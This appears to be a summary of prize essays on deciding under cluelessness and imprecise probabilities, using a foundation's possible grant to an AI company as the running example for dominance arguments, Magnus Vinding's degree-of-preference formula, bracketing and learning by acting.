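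The winning essay accepted sets of probabilities and showed that they can still rule out some options. The earlier grant was worth +60 or −40, and declining it was worth 0. Suppose a half-hearted version is worth +25 or −25. It is never the best choice, but neither alternative beats it under both probabilities. A coin toss between the two alternatives does, because it is worth +30 or −20 on average. One judge admired the argument but noted how easily an option can avoid being ruled out. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company could be the best choice under one set of probabilities and terrible under another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

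Magnus Vinding, who shared second place for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The AI grant runs from −40 to +60, so its midpoint is 10, its half-width is 50, and its score against declining it is 0.2. A smaller project with a range of −2 to +10 scores 0.67, although its midpoint is only 4. The formula therefore formalizes the cluster thinker's preference for robust options. One judge objected that nobody can say where such ranges begin and end. This is a serious problem for the formula, because the smaller project's score would fall to zero if its range started at −10 instead of −2.

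Other replies recommend bracketing, which means setting aside the effects people are clueless about and basing decisions on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks this would arguably favour causes with near-term benefits, while someone who insists on a best guess about everything should include even the strangest considerations. A donor who wants to ignore the problem therefore has to decide whether she means bracketing or making a best guess about everything. *A case for ignoring unawareness* considers this objection but still defends ignoring the problem on practical grounds.

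*The Learning Trap* simulated agents that couldn't compare their options. One picked freely among them, and what it learned by acting reduced the options from eleven to one. Another kept to a default, learned nothing and still couldn't compare them. This is a good reason for the foundation to start with a small grant to the AI company and record what happens. Within a few years it could see whether the research made the company's products easier to sell or changed what the company told legislators, but it might never see whether the grant made a catastrophe more likely.
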